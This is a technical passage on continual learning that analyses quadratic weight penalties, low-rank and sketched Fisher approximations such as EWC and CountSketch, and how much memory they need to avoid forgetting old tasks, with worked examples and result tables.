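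Engineers call this recursion recursive least squares. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (2025) connects continual learning with the older field of adaptive filtering and dates the basic idea to at least 1960, when Widrow and Hoff proposed Adaline, a single-layer network. Adaline's training rule carries forward only the weights, and it corrects the current error while changing them as little as possible.

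Zhao and colleagues studied which penalty matrix is best when the learner may use any matrix at all. They measure the squared distance between the learned and true weights, and assume given inputs, aligned axes and one set of true weights. The optimum is easy to derive in one direction. Let e_j be the expected squared error of the old weight. Mixing it with the new task's estimate gives the smallest error when

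γ_j = σ²/(n e_j).

The penalty in each direction should be stronger the more accurate the old weight is. After one task, e_j = σ²/(n g_j) and the best penalty is g_j. After several tasks of equal size, the best penalty is the sum of their eigenvalues in that direction, so the penalty matrix is again A. Zhao and colleagues prove that the optimal penalty gives an error of the same order as joint training.

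They also prove that, without a penalty and with fewer examples than weights in each task, the squared weight error after any task is at least σ² divided by the largest eigenvalue of that task's covariance. If that eigenvalue and σ² are both 1, the error is at least 1 even after a thousand tasks, and even if the previous weights were exactly right. For a penalty with a single γ, they use the pair diag(1, ε) and diag(ε, 1) to show that the error can exceed that of a matrix penalty by any factor.

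The second result is less worrying for the two-task protocol, because the learner that Zhao and colleagues analyse also penalises its first fit, which pulls the weights towards zero. If the first fit has no penalty and the tasks have equally many examples, the best γ in the formula above is √ε, and the error is then always less than twice that of joint training. For the two bowls used earlier, where ε = 0.01, the error is 1.67 times that of joint training. The third example in *Fixed Design* is more serious, since the gap there grows in proportion to n.

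The penalty may need to vary for reasons other than curvature. Karpel and Soudry consider inputs with the same variance in every direction, fewer examples than weights, and starting weights that are wrong in only a few coordinates. They prove that a single γ fails in this setting. A likely reason, given the rule γ_j = σ²/(n e_j), is that most of the starting weights are already correct and should hardly move, while the wrong ones need to move freely. A learner can measure a task's curvature before deleting the data, but it rarely has information about which weights are wrong.

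### Paying for k directions

Zhao and colleagues don't limit the size of the matrix. In *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, Li and colleagues treat that size as a variable and give upper and lower bounds on the excess risk. They measure memory by the number of vectors needed to define the penalty.

Both tasks share the true weights w*, and the label noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The learner fits w₁ by least squares and then uses the quadratic penalty (w − w₁)ᵀM(w − w₁), with an importance matrix M built from task 1's curvature.

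The results for a general M apply to *one-hot* inputs, which have a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. The 1 is in position i with probability g_i in task 1 and h_i in task 2. Both covariance matrices are then diagonal, with these probabilities as their eigenvalues.

One-hot inputs make it possible to see exactly where the excess risk comes from. Write ĝ_i and ĥ_i for the fractions of the two training sets in which position i actually appears. If M is diagonal with entries γ_i, the excess risk is the sum of a bias and a variance:

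bias = Σ_i (g_i + h_i) · (1 − g_i)ⁿ · E[(γ_i/(γ_i + ĥ_i))²] · (w*_i)²

variance = (σ²/n) · Σ_i (g_i + h_i) · E[(ĥ_i + γ_i²/ĝ_i)/(ĥ_i + γ_i)²].

E is the average over random training inputs. When position i never appears in task 1, the term with ĝ_i drops out. When γ_i and ĥ_i are both zero, the old weight does not change, and the fraction in the bias counts as 1.

The bias comes from weights that the learner couldn't estimate from task 1. The factor (1 − g_i)ⁿ is the probability that position i is missing from all n examples. It is about 37 per cent when g_i = 1/n and below 1 per cent when g_i = 5/n. The weight at a missing position starts at zero, and it stays wrong if the penalty holds it there or if the position is also missing from task 2's examples.

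For example, let n = 1,000, g_i = 0.0001, h_i = 0.01 and w*_i = 1. Task 1 misses this direction 90 per cent of the time, and task 2 samples it about ten times. The bias is negligible without a penalty, but setting γ_i = 0.01 raises it to about 0.0025, more than twice the usual error of σ²/n per direction under joint training.

The variance has the same structure as in the fixed-design analysis, with the sampled fractions in place of known eigenvalues.

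From their bounds, Li and colleagues derive a rule for choosing M:

- if g_i ≥ 1/n, keep direction i with weight γ_i = g_i;
- if g_i < 1/n, leave it out.

With this M, the learner performs comparably to joint training. At the threshold, task 1 is expected to contain one example of the direction. Below it, the learner has usually learned nothing about that weight from task 1, and errors in the weight hardly affect its score on task 1. Even if task 2 replaces the old weight with an estimate from a single example, the added error on task 1 is only g_iσ², which is less than σ²/n. Keeping such a direction with weight g_i would also do little harm, so the purpose of the cutoff is to save memory.

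A learner doesn't know the true probabilities, and applying the rule to the sampled fractions saves no memory because every position that appears in the sample has ĝ_i ≥ 1/n. A usable cutoff on measured eigenvalues has to be a few times higher than 1/n. It also has to match the scale of the inputs. One-hot inputs have length 1, so their eigenvalues add up to 1. For other inputs, the threshold corresponding to 1/n is tr(G)/n, which is 0.02 for 200 input dimensions of variance 1 and 10,000 examples.

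### How the risk falls as k grows

The rule gives the number of directions needed to match joint training. With a smaller budget, the learner has to drop some directions above the threshold. The best ones to drop are usually those with the smallest g_i, since the learner can't know h_i in advance.

Suppose that task 1's eigenvalues fall as a power law, g_i = i^(−α), and that the learner keeps the first k directions with γ_i = g_i. Its excess risk is then at most a constant times

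(joint-training risk) × (1 + n/k^α).

The factor comes from the fixed-design formula, in which each retained direction adds σ²/n to the error, as in joint training. An omitted direction adds (σ²/n)(1 + g_i/ĥ_i) if task 2 samples it. With one-hot inputs, a direction that appears in task 2 appears at least once, so ĥ_i is at least 1/n and g_i/ĥ_i is at most n g_i. The largest omitted eigenvalue is below k^(−α), so no direction adds more than 1 + n/k^α times its error under joint training. Random test inputs change this bound only by a constant factor.

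The table gives the factor for n = 10,000.

| Directions kept | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 113 | 26 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 29 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 11 | 2 | 1.01 |
| k at which the factor is 2 | 464 | 100 | about 22 |

The factor reaches 2 when k equals n^(1/α), which is also where the eigenvalues fall below 1/n. The decay rate α matters most here. In a network with a million weights, 464 directions would take up about 1.9 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and 22 directions would take up 88 megabytes. As α approaches 1, the learner needs nearly as many directions as it had examples, so it gains little by storing directions instead of the examples themselves.

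The bound is pessimistic for intermediate k because it treats every direction as if it were the worst omitted one. Suppose there are 100 weights, with α = 2 and n = 10,000, and task 2 has h_i = 1/n in every direction the learner drops. The excess risk is 0.01, the joint-training value, plus σ² times the sum of the omitted eigenvalues. For k = 20, the total is 0.049, or 4.9 times the joint-training risk, compared with a bound of 26 times. For k = 50, it is 0.020, or twice the joint-training risk, compared with a bound of 5 times.

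For one-hot inputs, the sum of the omitted directions' eigenvalues is also a better guide to the budget. Whatever task 2 is, the noise it adds to task 1 through those directions is at most about σ² times this sum. A learner can calculate the sum before it deletes task 1's data, without knowing anything about task 2.

The sum also shows that k has to grow with the dataset size n only if the goal is to keep pace with joint training, and that a fixed k is enough for a fixed error target. When α = 2, staying within a factor of two of joint training requires k to grow as √n, because joint training keeps improving with more data. For the same α, about 100 directions are enough to keep the added error below 0.01σ² at any n. That tolerance takes only 7 directions when α = 3, but about 40,000 when α = 1.5. One-hot probabilities have to add up to 1, which multiplies all these eigenvalues by a constant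 and lowers the counts somewhat.

### One direction too few

A low-rank penalty does worst when task 1 has no minor directions to drop. Li and colleagues construct such a case with k + 1 directions that task 1 uses equally (g_i = 1/(k + 1)) and task 2 barely samples (h_i = 1/n). They prove that for any importance matrix of rank k, the excess risk stays above a constant however large n becomes.

The constant depends on k. The one unprotected direction adds (σ²/n)(g_i/h_i) = σ²/(k + 1) under the fixed-design formula. With random one-hot inputs, task 2 has no samples in that direction 37 per cent of the time, and the direction adds about 0.48σ²/(k + 1) on average. The figures below use σ² = 1 and n = 10,000.

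| k | Added by the missing direction | Joint-training risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 0.0101 |

When a learner is missing one direction, forgetting is more than a thousand times the joint-training risk if it keeps one direction, and less than half that risk if it keeps a hundred. Forgetting and joint-training risk are equal near k = 70, or roughly 0.7√n. Missing a single direction is therefore a serious problem when the budget is very small but a mild one when it is large. If many directions are missing, each one adds to the forgetting.

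The case also shows that a learner can protect every direction without storing a vector for each. All k + 1 eigenvalues are equal, so one penalty strength, γ = 1/(k + 1), protects every direction by exactly the right amount and brings the excess risk down to that of joint training. The learner stores only that number. The theorem doesn't cover this penalty because γ times the identity matrix has full rank. Li and colleagues prove a limit only for low-rank penalties, and a limit on arbitrary methods with the same memory would need a different kind of proof.

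### What a stored direction costs

Counting vectors also overstates the memory that one-hot inputs require. Their directions are the coordinate axes, so a learner can store each one as a position and a curvature value, which takes two numbers instead of d. It can store all d axes as the diagonal of a matrix, which takes d numbers. For a model with 200 weights, the complete curvature then takes 200 numbers, while the usual method of counting 50 directions as full vectors gives 10,000.

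The theorem becomes relevant to real memory once we rotate the axes. If we apply the same rotation to every input in both tasks and to the true weights, every risk stays the same, because least squares and quadratic penalties depend only on lengths and angles. But the retained directions are now arbitrary vectors that each take d numbers to store. Keeping k of them therefore means storing kd numbers, and a diagonal can no longer replace them.

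The two-weight example at the start shows how poorly a diagonal penalty can perform. If the inputs are rotated by 45 degrees, both diagonal entries of G become (1 + n⁻²)/2, about 0.5, so the penalty is the same in every direction. However the learner scales it, the excess risk is at least 0.501, the value for the best single γ. Storing the rotated first direction also takes two numbers, but still gives an excess risk of 0.002.

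*Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* reaches the same conclusion about elastic weight consolidation, which can forget catastrophically even under otherwise ideal conditions if its diagonal matrix poorly approximates the old tasks' curvature. Karpel and Soudry note that most methods use diagonals, yet several experimental studies found that a single γ performs about as well. Poor approximation may be part of the reason, since a diagonal has little to add if the important directions are combinations of many weights. The finding doesn't rule out that a better record of the curvature would help.

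### Inputs that are not one-hot

Each one-hot example involves only one direction, so a very rare direction usually doesn't appear in task 2 and its weight doesn't change. Most real inputs, however, have a component in every direction. If task 2 has more examples than weights, least squares then estimates every weight, even those with extremely weak evidence. In that case ĥ_i is no longer bounded below by 1/n, and small eigenvalues are no longer guaranteed to be safe to drop.

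Suppose n = 1,000, g_i = 0.0005 and h_i = 0.000001, with σ² = 1. The 1/n rule drops this direction. With one-hot inputs, task 2 has about a one in a thousand chance of sampling it, so the expected damage is negligible. With dense inputs, the damage from dropping it is g_i/(n h_i) = 0.5.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in two of the simulated problems from the previous section: Q(15,0), where task 2 reverses the order of the first fifteen eigenvalues, and Q(15,15), where it also reverses the next fifteen. At n = 5,000, the 1/n rule keeps 13 directions. The fixed-design formula gives these excess risks:

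| What the learner keeps besides w₁ | Q(15,0) | Q(15,15) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 1 direction | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 directions | 0.081 | 4.4 |
| 13 directions | 0.077 | 4.4 |
| 20 directions | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| Joint training | 0.040 | 0.040 |

On Q(15,0) the rule keeps more directions than necessary, since five do almost as well as thirteen. The rule fails on Q(15,15), where the sixteenth direction has an eigenvalue of only 0.00003 in task 1. Task 2's eigenvalue in that direction is more than ten thousand times smaller, so the new estimate there is noisy enough to damage performance on task 1. Keeping twenty directions is enough, but the learner can't determine that from task 1's data alone.

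Part of the remaining gap is harmless. Many of the 200 directions are equally weak in both tasks. A learner that omits them has twice the error of joint training along those directions, because it estimates them from task 2's examples alone.

As a defence, the learner can keep k directions with their own weights and penalise all remaining movement with one small weight γ, which requires storing only one more number. It doesn't need to store the remaining directions, because it can calculate the movement along them by subtracting the movement along the retained ones from the total. On Q(15,15), keeping 13 directions and setting γ to about 0.00000024 reduces the excess risk from 4.4 to 0.076. Setting γ to 1/(k + 1) also solves the hard case when the learner keeps one direction too few.

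The background penalty still needs tuning because it can be too strong. In the two-weight example, a penalty of 0.001 on the second direction would add 0.25, because it would preserve an old weight that is almost pure noise. A penalty of 0.00001 would add only 0.0001. The two-error check described for γ applies here too. If the old-task error rises during training on task 2, the first thing to try is a stronger background penalty, which takes no extra memory, and then more directions.

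Li and colleagues prove less about dense inputs. For Gaussian inputs, they bound the excess risk of the unpenalised learner and show that it forgets a lot when the two covariance matrices differ. The evidence for learners that keep k directions comes from simulation. According to a secondary summary, they used Gaussian inputs with 200 weights and averaged 20 runs. Keeping one direction reduced forgetting only partly, while keeping five made the learner improve with n at the same rate as joint training. At n = 5,000, 15 or fewer directions were enough to match the performance of joint training. Those results resemble the Q(15,0) column above, but Q(15,15) shows that they depend on task 2 sampling the omitted directions reasonably well.

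### More tasks and neural networks

Li and colleagues extend the rule to longer sequences by applying the 1/n threshold at each task t, with γ_i^(t) = g_i^(t) for the directions above it. The error depends heavily on whether the eigenvalues g_i^(t) reflect all earlier tasks or only the latest one. If all tasks are identical and the penalty reflects only the latest, the learner weights its old estimate and the new one equally at every task, however many tasks the old estimate draws on. Its squared weight error then settles at one third of the error from a single task. With the running sum A, the error after T tasks is 1/T of the single-task error. After 100 tasks, the error with the latest-task penalty is about 33 times the error with the running sum.

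The running sum creates its own memory problem. If each task adds k new directions, the learner must keep kT directions after T tasks, up to the limit of d. Without further compression, k stays small only when the tasks share most of their important directions.

Li and colleagues obtain similar bias and variance results for neural networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights replaces the input vector, and G becomes the average outer product of these gradients.

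The approach was also tested on two-task versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The second task rearranges the pixels of every image in the permuted version and turns the images in the rotated version. The learner built penalties of different ranks using principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the largest eigenvalues. An intermediate amount of memory prevented some but not all forgetting, as the theory predicts. But two tasks on small images are a limited test, and they don't show whether a large network's eigenvalues fall fast enough for keeping only k directions to be practical.

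Theory gives limited help in choosing how many directions to keep. Peng and colleagues point out that existing results on penalty methods rely on linear models, the kernel regime or shared minimisers. Their own guarantee drops some of these restrictions but is informative only for the few most recent tasks, which they take as a sign that penalty methods are limited.

Principal component analysis takes a lot of computation on the gradients of a neural network, so Li and colleagues recommend replacing it with CountSketch, a random compression that takes much less computation but doesn't give exact directions.

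## Approximating the important directions in a large model

The 1/n rule assumes that the learner can compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the old task's curvature, which takes a lot of memory or computation in a large network. With 397,510 weights and 60,000 training images, a table with one gradient per image holds 24 billion numbers, or about 95 gigabytes. Iterative methods can find the leading eigenvectors without storing the table, but they must go through the old data many times. Most continual learners therefore store an approximation of the importance matrix that is easier to compute.

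### Building the matrix from gradients

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, set the pattern for these methods. After task 1, the learner takes each example x and computes the gradient of the log-probability that the network assigns to its label. This gradient, g_x, has one number per weight. The average of g_x g_xᵀ over the examples is a d × d matrix F, called the Fisher information matrix. As an importance matrix, it gives the penalty

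(w − w₁)ᵀ F (w − w₁) = average over x of (g_x · (w − w₁))².

A change to the weights therefore causes a lot of forgetting if it lines up with the gradients of many old examples. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, F is G divided by σ².

Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the Fisher information matrix F because it equals the matrix of second derivatives of the loss near a minimum, can be computed from first derivatives alone and never makes a penalty negative. They kept only its diagonal, the average squared gradient of each weight, so the run time grows linearly with the number of weights and examples.

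The diagonal is still a common choice. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses it to save memory, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes it as what EWC uses in practice. It can also be approximated without a separate calculation, because optimisers such as Adam already keep a running average of squared gradients. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that EWC did slightly better with this average than with the Fisher diagonal in all three of its continual-learning tests.

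Implementations differ in which label they use for the gradient. The exact Fisher computes a gradient for every class and weights it by the network's predicted probability for that class. The empirical Fisher uses only the true label. If the network already assigns that label a probability near one, the gradient is close to zero, so an important weight can look unimportant. Some popular software libraries also sum the gradients over a whole batch before squaring them.

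*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared these versions on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five tasks. Average accuracy was 69.5 per cent without a penalty, 84.9 with the exact Fisher, 83.3 with the empirical one and 83.4 with the batched one. Computing the exact Fisher on 500 examples per task gave 84.6 per cent and cut total training time by about a third. The exact version beat the empirical one by 1.6 points, but each average has a standard error of about 0.7, so this is modest evidence that it is better. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) also finds that the exact version generally does better when the penalty is applied to low-rank adapters. Van de Ven advises computing the exact Fisher on fewer examples when computation is scarce.

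### What the diagonal leaves out

A diagonal ignores interactions between weights, which is why it failed on the rotated two-weight problem in the previous section.

*Lifelong Learning with Sketched Structural Regularization* (Li et al., 2021), which introduced sketched penalties, measured how much this matters in a network small enough that the whole matrix could be computed. The network had 8,770 weights and learned five simple two-dimensional classification tasks. The error in the table is the sum of squared differences between the approximate and true entries, divided by the sum of the squared true entries.

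| What the learner keeps | Numbers stored | Work on the old data | Relative squared error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 8,770 | one pass | 94.7% | 88.0% |
| Blocks of 50 × 50 | about 223,000 | one pass | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| Sketch with 50 rows | 438,500 | one pass | 8.1% | 92.1% |
| Best 50 directions | 438,500 | eigenvector computation | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Full matrix | about 38.5 million | one pass, d² operations per example | 0 | 95.7% |

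The blocks had a smaller matrix error than the diagonal but a lower accuracy, so matrix error alone is an unreliable guide to forgetting. The accuracies are also uncertain, because they varied by 4 to 10 points between runs and Li and colleagues used the same penalty strength for every method, which may have disadvantaged some.

De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) found an even poorer match between the diagonal and the full Fisher matrix in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on handwritten digits, the overlap was 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which corresponds to a relative squared error of about 99 per cent. Task 1's loss rose less during training on task 2 when the penalty used the full matrix rather than the diagonal.

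Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already found signs of this weakness. They trained an agent on one Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights that were unimportant according to the diagonal harmed the agent's performance less than noise spread evenly. But noise restricted to weights with an estimated importance of zero, which should have done no harm, did as much as the concentrated noise. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

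### Blocks and low-rank penalties

A block-diagonal matrix keeps the interactions within groups of weights and drops those between groups. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) treats each layer as one block. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, so its block would have more than two billion distinct entries. The method therefore approximates the block by a Kronecker product of two 256 × 256 matrices, the covariance of the layer's inputs and the covariance of the gradients at its outputs. Together these have 65,792 distinct entries, only 256 more than the diagonal. The approximation assumes that the inputs and the gradients vary independently.

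A low-rank matrix instead keeps a few directions that run through the whole network. *Continual Learning with Quasi-Newton Methods* (Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme, 2025) shows how to build one without computing eigenvectors. The learner picks M small random moves away from w₁, measures how each one changes the gradient of the loss, and uses the results to add a rank-M correction to EWC's diagonal. It stores M + 1 vectors per task. The table gives average accuracy after the last task, in per cent, with M = 20.

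| Test | Diagonal (EWC) | Kronecker blocks | Diagonal plus rank 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, 20 tasks | 79.3 | 94.7 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 11 tasks | 61.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 44.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Five different image datasets | 70.6 | 77.6 | 79.2 |

Kronecker blocks were clearly more accurate on the first test, the only one with a plain fully connected network. The low-rank correction was more accurate on the three tests with convolutional networks, though only slightly on Tiny ImageNet. It used about ten times as much memory as EWC even for a single old task, so the methods weren't compared at equal memory. Raising M from 10 to 20 improved accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and on Tiny ImageNet it reduced accuracy by 0.6 points.

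One direction may sometimes be enough. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that the Fisher matrix of diffusion models, which generate images, is close to rank 1. A rank-1 penalty requires storing d numbers, the same as a diagonal penalty. Li and colleagues also found that a single direction sometimes matched or beat the 50-row sketch in the 8,770-weight network.

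*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) reports that one to six directions, measured in the network's outputs, accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the forgetting. This is encouraging for small memories, but it doesn't mean that storing six vectors is enough. The directions that a second task disturbs depend on the task, and the learner has to choose which ones to store before it sees that task's data.

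### How CountSketch works

CountSketch compresses the gradients by adding them together at random. Li and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Assign each old example at random to one of t groups, and give it a random sign, plus or minus.
2. In each group, multiply every example's gradient by its sign and add up the results. The sum is one row of d numbers.
3. Store the t rows and delete the examples.
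4. During task 2, take the dot product of each row with w − w₁, square it, add up the squares and divide by n. This replaces the exact penalty.

The gradient of a signed sum of losses is the signed sum of the gradients, so the learner needs only one gradient computation per row and a single pass through the data.

For example, take a model with two weights and four old examples, with gradients (3, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Suppose that the first and third examples land in one group with signs plus and minus, and the other two land in the second group with two plus signs. The stored rows are

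(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0) and (2, 0) + (2, 1) = (4, 1).

Suppose training on task 2 moves the weights by (1, −1). The dot products with the four original gradients are 2, 2, 0 and 1, so the exact penalty, before dividing by n, is 4 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 9. The dot products with the sketch's two rows are 2 and 3, so the sketch gives 4 + 9 = 13. The diagonal is (18, 3), which gives 18 + 3 = 21.

The sketch overestimates the penalty because squaring a group's sum also produces a cross term, here 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. If the fourth example had received a minus sign, the cross term would have been −4 and the penalty 5. The average of 13 and 5 is 9, the exact value. The random signs make the sketch correct on average, and more rows make it less variable because fewer examples share a group. The batched version of the Fisher diagonal also adds gradients in groups, but without random signs, so its cross terms don't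 necessarily cancel.

### How many rows a sketch needs

The required number of rows depends on the matrix's effective rank. Li and colleagues measure this by the stable rank r, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. r equals d if all directions matter equally and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. In their small network, r was 1.26.

Their guarantee is that, with t = O(r²/ε²) rows, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that

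|sketched penalty − exact penalty| ≤ ε × (largest eigenvalue) × ‖w − w₁‖²

for every possible w at once. Neither the number of weights nor the number of examples appears in the formula for t. Halving ε takes four times as many rows, and so does doubling the stable rank.

The bound holds for every w at once, which matters because the move is determined during training, after the learner has drawn the sketch. For a single move chosen in advance, the typical error of a sketch with 50 rows is at most 20 per cent of the exact penalty. But a sketch with t rows leaves at least d − t directions with no penalty, and training can move along them.

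The guarantee doesn't justify the 50 rows used in the experiments. Even with r = 1.26 and the unknown constant set to 1, an ε of 0.1 requires 159 rows. The guarantee also bounds error relative to the largest eigenvalue, so the error can exceed the curvature in directions with small eigenvalues. In the Q(15,15) simulations above, the learner's success depended on the sixteenth direction, whose eigenvalue was 0.00003, compared with 1 for the largest. An ε of 0.1 allows an error more than 3,000 times the curvature in that direction.

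Adding a small background penalty might reduce the number of rows needed. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) studies sketches of the Fisher matrix used to estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. The sketch size has to grow with the rank of the matrix unless a background term λ is added in every direction, in which case it grows with tr(F(F + λI)⁻¹), which roughly counts the eigenvalues above λ. The proof doesn't cover continual learning, but the background penalty γ from the previous section plays a similar role to λ.

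### Results on image tasks

Li and colleagues compared 50-row sketches with diagonals on two benchmarks, without telling the network which task an image came from. Permuted MNIST had ten tasks. CIFAR-100 had five, which shared the same broad categories but used different objects, for example dolphins in one task and whales in another. Besides EWC, they tested two related methods, memory aware synapses (MAS) and sliced Cramer preservation (SCP), which build the matrix from gradients of the network's outputs instead of its loss. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over all tasks.

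| Method | Permuted MNIST, diagonal | Permuted MNIST, sketch | CIFAR-100, diagonal | CIFAR-100, sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 88.3 | 89.8 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| MAS | 86.7 | 90.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| SCP | 88.6 | 90.4 | 62.2 | 66.8 |

The sketch performed better in all six comparisons, but the gains were small relative to the increase in memory, and results on CIFAR-100 varied by 3 to 5 points between runs. On permuted MNIST, most of the improvement came from the early tasks, and even sketches with 20 rows outperformed the diagonals. Larger sketches mainly helped the later tasks, which suggests they reduced intransigence.

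When a network is large and its inputs are small, storing the sketch can take more memory than storing all the data from one task. The permuted-MNIST network had about 1.46 million weights, so a sketch with 50 rows contains about 73 million numbers, while one task's 60,000 images and labels contain only 47 million.

### When a sketch is enough and when a diagonal fails

Reinhard Heckel independently studied the same idea in *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*. The Jacobian is the table of gradients of the network's predictions, with one row per example. Heckel compresses it to s rows by multiplying it by a random Gaussian matrix.

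For linear models, Heckel proves that the sketched learner stays close to joint training if s is large compared with

(sum of task 1's eigenvalues) / (smallest eigenvalue that training has to fit).

This is a stricter requirement than a small stable rank, because the denominator is the smallest relevant eigenvalue instead of the largest. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the learner has to fit ten directions, the ratio is about 164. The bound also has a factor of 8 outside a square root, so it is informative only above about 10,500 rows (64 × 164). A similar result holds for very wide two-layer networks, and the learner can compute the relevant quantities from its data.

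If task 1's inputs vary equally in every direction, s has to be of order d. A sketch with d rows stores d² numbers, about twice as many as the full symmetric matrix. Sketching saves memory only when the eigenvalues fall quickly.

In Heckel's experiments, the comparison between methods depended on the model and the test. On ten permuted-MNIST tasks, a network with 397,510 weights did almost as well with EWC as with joint training. A uniform penalty also came within 2 points after Heckel tuned its strength separately for each layer's weights and biases. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that a uniform penalty kept their network from learning the second task properly, so part of EWC's advantage in their experiment may have come from tuning. With a much smaller model that is linear in its weights, EWC fell well behind, but a sketch with 400 rows almost matched joint training.

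A simplified problem shows why a diagonal can work even when it is a poor approximation. Each task is to separate two Gaussian clouds, centred at μ and −μ. If all entries of μ have the same magnitude in both tasks, and the two tasks' centres don't point in opposing directions, some penalty strength makes EWC optimal. The diagonal then has the same value for every weight, so EWC penalises changes to all weights equally. Heckel argues that permuted MNIST roughly fits this description because most pixels are either black or white. But Heckel also proves that, in three or more dimensions, EWC in some cases makes at least one and a half times as many errors as the best classifier, whatever the penalty strength or amount of data. Success on permuted MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a diagonal will work elsewhere.

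In the second, harder test, the model learned the digits two at a time and then had to recognise all of them without being told which pair an image came from. EWC failed, but in the linear model a sketch with 100 rows did almost as well as joint training.

De Haan and colleagues found no such improvement in an ordinary network. In their version of this test, EWC reached 19.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.3 per cent without any protection and 98.2 per cent for joint training. In a smaller two-task experiment, even the full Fisher matrix failed. They argue that a penalty on the weights can't fix this, however accurate its curvature, because each new example lowers the scores of the old classes in a different way and the penalty counteracts only one of these ways.

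That argument is too broad, since an exact penalty reproduces joint training in a linear model with squared error, whatever the tasks are. A more likely cause is that the curvature of a network's loss changes as its weights move. A network trained on only zeros and ones gives other digits a probability near zero, so the Fisher matrix shows almost no curvature for the weights that set those digits' scores. Small changes to these weights are harmless, but task 2 requires changes large enough to harm performance on task 1. A better approximation of the matrix at w₁ can't correct this.

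### What to measure before choosing

The learner has to choose its approximation while it still has the old data, but a few hundred examples are enough for a useful estimate.

1. Take about 500 old examples, draw a label for each from the network's own predictions and compute the gradients. For a million weights, this takes two gigabytes of temporary memory. Then compute the dot product of every pair of gradients. The eigenvalues of this 500 × 500 table, divided by 500, are the nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for those examples. Repeat with more examples to check that the results are stable.
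2. Compute the stable rank and the share of the eigenvalue sum that the first k directions leave out. Also compute the diagonal's relative squared error, which is 1 minus the sum of its squared entries divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues.
3. If one or two directions carry nearly the whole sum, store those. If 20 to 50 directions do, use a low-rank penalty, or a sketch if computing the directions takes too long. A sketch needs far more rows as the stable rank rises: by the r² rule, going from 1.26 to 10 takes about 63 times as many. If the eigenvalues fall slowly, try Kronecker blocks for fully connected layers and a diagonal elsewhere.
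4. Test the candidate with noise, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did. Change the weights in directions that the penalty rates as cheap and measure the loss on old examples that played no part in step 1. The rise should be about half of (w − w₁)ᵀM(w − w₁), where M is the approximate Fisher matrix before any scaling by a penalty strength. If it is much larger, the approximation is missing important directions, however small its matrix error.
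5. Tune the penalty strength again for the chosen approximation. In an earlier two-task version of their CIFAR-100 test, Li and colleagues used a strength 1,000 times smaller for sketched EWC than for the diagonal version.

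## Holding the memory at a fixed size as tasks accumulate

Storing separate directions for every task soon takes too much memory. For the network with a million weights, 10 directions from each of 100 tasks would take four gigabytes, a thousand times as much as the network itself. To keep memory at a fixed size, the learner has to merge each new task's directions into the ones it already holds and drop the excess.

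Models small enough to store the running sum of covariance matrices don't need to merge anything.

### A merge by hand

Take a model with three weights and room for two retained directions. After task 1, the learner holds (1, 0, 0) with weight 1 and (0, 1, 0) with weight 0.5. Task 2 adds (0, 0.6, 0.8), also with weight 0.5. If the weights move by (m₁, m₂, m₃), the exact penalty is

m₁² + 0.5m₂² + 0.5(0.6m₂ + 0.8m₃)².

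Dropping task 2's direction would lose a weight of 0.5. The learner can do better because the last two directions overlap. Three perpendicular directions give exactly the same penalty:

| Direction | Weight |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, −2)/√5 | 0.2 |

The second direction lies midway between the two overlapping ones, and the third points along their difference. Keeping the first and second directions loses a weight of only 0.2.

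The loss stays hidden until a later task moves the weights along (0, 1, −2), raising the second weight and lowering the third by twice as much. A third task will do this if its second input is almost always twice its third. The two changes then cancel in nearly every prediction, so label noise can push the weights far in this direction. Task 1 uses the second input without the third, so the changes don't cancel there and its predictions get worse.

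With n = 1,000, σ² = 1 and a curvature of 0.001 for task 3 along the dropped direction, the fixed-design formula gives a damage of (σ²/n)(0.2/0.001) = 0.2. This is 200 times what joint training would lose in that direction. If task 3's curvature in that direction were 0.2, the damage would be 0.001.

Merging works well when tasks share directions. If every task adds 10 new perpendicular directions of equal weight, a learner with room for 50 has to start dropping some at task 6. After 20 tasks, it protects a quarter of the 200 directions that matter.

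### Averaging sketches

The rows of a sketch are random mixtures, so the learner can't rank them and drop the least important. In their 2021 paper on sketched penalties, Li and colleagues add the sketches together instead:

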